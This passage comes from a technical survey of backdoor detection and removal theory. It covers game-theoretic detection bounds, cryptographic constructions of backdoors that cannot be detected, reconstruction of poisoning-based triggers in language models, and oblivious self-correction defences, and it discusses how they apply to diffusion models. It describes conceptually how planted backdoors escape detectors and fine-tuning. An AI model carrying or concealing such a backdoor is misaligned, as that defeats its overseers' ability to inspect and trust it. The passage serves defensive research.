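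Averaging is also useless if the attacker corrupts the model's answers on every input near the chosen one. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, explain that a malicious trainer can do this without noticeably reducing the model's overall accuracy. The model then gives the attacker's answer on every noisy copy, so averaging gives that answer too. UFID looks for this kind of agreement, but a clean classifier also tends to give the same answer throughout a small neighbourhood.

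### A game between attacker and defender

In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study input-level detection because the 2022 theorems make model-level detection impossible in general. Their game concerns a class $\mathcal F$ of functions that output 0 or 1, such as all circuits up to a certain size.

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function $f$ from the class.
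2. Chance picks a trigger $x^*$ from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class. It must differ from $f$ on the trigger, but on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, each with a probability of one half, and has to tell which.

The defender sees the function's full description and can run it on as many random inputs as time allows.

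The attacker has to commit to $f$ before seeing the trigger, because otherwise defence could be impossible. Suppose that every function in the class outputs 1 on one special input and 0 on all others. An attacker who already knew the trigger could choose an original function whose special input was the trigger, and a backdoored function with a different, randomly chosen special input. The backdoor would then change the output on the trigger from 1 to 0. Whether or not the function was backdoored, the defender would see a function with a random special input and an unrelated random input, and so could not tell the two cases apart.

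The theory is also limited by its assumption that the trigger is random. Real attackers choose their own triggers, so a guarantee for this game does not necessarily cover a backdoor that works only for a phrase such as "beautiful cat".

With unlimited computing time, the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

$$\max\!\left(\tfrac12,\ 1-\Theta(\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal F)\,\varepsilon)\right)$$

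The VC dimension, $\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal F)$, is the largest number of inputs to which the class $\mathcal F$ can assign every possible combination of labels. The symbol $\Theta$ means "equal up to a constant factor". Detection is therefore reliable when the fraction of inputs the backdoor affects is far smaller than $1/\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal F)$.

The winning strategy is to learn a new function from the suspect function's outputs on random inputs and use it to predict the output on the input under test. The defender repeats this with fresh samples, takes a majority vote of the predictions, and raises an alarm if the vote disagrees with the suspect function's output. Each new function is learned from only about $1/(5\varepsilon)$ samples, so there is at most about a one-in-five chance that those samples include any input that the backdoor affects.

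The proof gives a failure rate of roughly $15\,\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal F)\,\varepsilon$. With a VC dimension of 100 and a backdoor that affects one input in a million, the defender fails about 0.15% of the time. With a VC dimension of one billion, the same guarantee would require a backdoor that affects no more than one input in ten trillion. The theorem is therefore not much help in defending a large neural network, although a real network may be easier to defend than the worst case in its class.

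This strategy resembles an observer more closely than most of the diffusion-model detectors do, though the comparison is an interpretation. The learned functions act as a nominal model, predicting the healthy response to the given input. Haselhorst and colleagues apply a similar idea in practice, with a reference model that learns from a suspect language model's activity on ordinary prompts.

### When cryptography prevents detection

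The strategy above can take exponential time. Christiano and colleagues show that an efficient version exists whenever an efficient algorithm can learn the class. But they prove that no efficient defender can protect the class of all polynomial-size circuits if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Even with the full circuit and the triggered input, an efficient defender can do essentially no better than guess at random.

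The backdoor in this proof changes the output on a single input, and it escapes detection only because the defender's computing time is limited. With unlimited time, a defender would almost always detect such a rare change, because the VC dimension of these circuits grows only polynomially.

Perturbing the input does not help this defender either, even though any change to the input breaks the trigger. The original function in the proof is pseudorandom, so its outputs look like coin tosses to anyone without its key. Changing one bit of either a clean input or the trigger therefore flips the output about half the time. A perturbation test works only if the responses to clean inputs follow some pattern, as they do in most useful classifiers and image generators. The theorem shows that no method works for every circuit, but not how well perturbation works on models with more regular behaviour.

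For decision trees, detecting a backdoor is easier than learning. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about its input and gives its answer at a final point called a leaf. If all inputs are equally likely, a leaf 20 questions deep receives about one input in a million, so in a tree with 1,000 leaves, at most 0.1% of random inputs reach a leaf that deep. The trigger for a rare backdoor must reach a deep leaf in either the original tree or the altered one. Because the trigger is random, it is unlikely to do so in the original, so it probably does in the altered tree. The defender can therefore run the tree once and raise an alarm if the path is unusually long.

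This test examines how the model computed its answer and ignores the answer itself. Detectors that measure attention or neuron activity inside a diffusion model are loosely similar, but no theorem shows that a rare trigger must leave a trace in those measurements.

### Reconstructing the trigger from examples

A defender who has collected many triggered inputs may be able to work out the rule that defines them. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves this for backdoors that the attacker plants only through the labels of poisoned training data. The proof treats planting a backdoor as learning. If a training procedure can teach a model to recognise the trigger from 1,000 labelled examples, a defender with 1,000 similar examples can run the same procedure and get an equally accurate recogniser. The attacker can't avoid this by choosing a rule that is too hard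 to learn, because the model wouldn't learn it either.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together with more examples when the secret was a single position in the input, but both stayed at chance when it was a cryptographically hard rule.

The result does not contradict the 2022 theorems, which concern attackers who change the model directly or tamper with the training randomness. The result also assumes that the defender already has representative triggered examples with correct labels. An attacker who uses the backdoor only a few times may never supply enough examples.

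### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* compares its approach to handwashing, which removes germs whether or not anyone can see them. The idea comes from methods for correcting unreliable programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo 100 but is wrong on 15% of inputs. To compute 27 + 58, we pick a random number such as 40 and have the program compute 27 + 40 = 67 and 58 − 40 = 18. It then adds the two results to get 85. If the errors are independent, all three steps are correct 61% of the time, so repeating the process with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

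Goldwasser and colleagues adapt this to models that predict a number when the correct answer is close to a linear function of the input. The defender chooses two random points on a line through the suspicious input so that each point on its own looks like an ordinary input. The model is probably accurate at both points, so the defender can extend the line between its answers to estimate the correct answer at the suspicious input. Suppose the correct answer is $2x + 1$ and a backdoor makes the model output 50 at $x = 3$. If the model gives 21 at $x = 10$ and 41 at $x = 20$, the estimate at $x = 3$ is 7, which is correct. The defender repeats this with other points and takes the median of the estimates.

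This test moves the input much farther than UFID or noise averaging does, so an attacker cannot defeat it by corrupting a small neighbourhood. The defender does not have to judge whether the original answer was suspicious, although a gap between 50 and 7 would also make a good alarm. The test needs no labelled data, and the number of queries does not grow with the size of the input, but the basic version can magnify the model's ordinary errors by a factor proportional to the number of input dimensions.

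The paper has similar results for polynomials and for a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees. In every case, the security guarantee requires the defender to know what kind of function gives the correct answers for the task, but not to trust the model.

Fine-tuning, a more familiar way to remove a backdoor without finding it, has no such guarantee. Choudhary and colleagues found that its effect on their backdoors varied with the model and dataset. The 2022 paper proves that an attacker can convert any neural network into one of similar size that computes the same function but does not change under gradient descent, the usual training method. A user who tried to fine-tune such a network for a new task would presumably notice that it had not changed.

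### Structure and computation

An undetectable attack on a linear plant leaves no evidence in the data, so more computing power does not help the defender, although another sensor might. In most of the cryptographic theorems, a defender with unlimited time could find evidence by trying every input, because the backdoored model gives the wrong output on some of them.

The two settings also differ in who holds the secret. A control engineer can expose a replay attack with a test signal that the attacker does not know. With a cryptographic backdoor, the attacker holds the secret, and the defender does not know which test input to apply.

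The result by Bogdanov and colleagues is closer to the control case. It covers deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input and whose later layers don't greatly magnify or shrink differences. The attacker chooses the random matrix so that adding a secret vector to any input hardly changes the output. Honest random matrices also have such vectors, but nobody can find them efficiently. The backdoored and honest models have almost the same probability distribution, so even a defender with unlimited computing power has only a small advantage in telling them apart. If the first layer reduced every 10,000 numbers to one, that advantage would be around 0.01, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

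This backdoor is an abnormally small response to one particular perturbation. Anyone who knows the secret vector can confirm the effect with two queries, but random perturbations are almost certain to miss it. A defender who has full access to a model and can test any input can therefore still have no efficient way to find the one that reveals the backdoor.

### Diffusion models

None of these papers contains a theorem about diffusion models. Most of the results concern classifiers or models that output a number, though Kalavasis and colleagues also cover language models. Stable Diffusion does not meet Bogdanov and colleagues' conditions because its first layer is trained rather than a fixed random matrix.

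Some of the arguments would probably carry over to text-to-image models. The signature theorem requires only that a model behave normally unless its input contains a valid signature. A closed image service could check its prompts for one, and customers who could only submit prompts would have no efficient way to discover the check. Kaneko's argument does not depend on the type of network either. It might apply to a backdoor like BadT2I, which the attacker plants through poisoned image-text pairs, if the defender could reliably tell whether an image contained the attacker's target. It would not apply to EvilEdit, which changes the weights directly.

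The five attacks used to test diffusion-model detectors have no cryptographic guarantee, so these theorems do not rule out a detector that catches all of them. No theorem guarantees that any current detector will catch the next attack, either.
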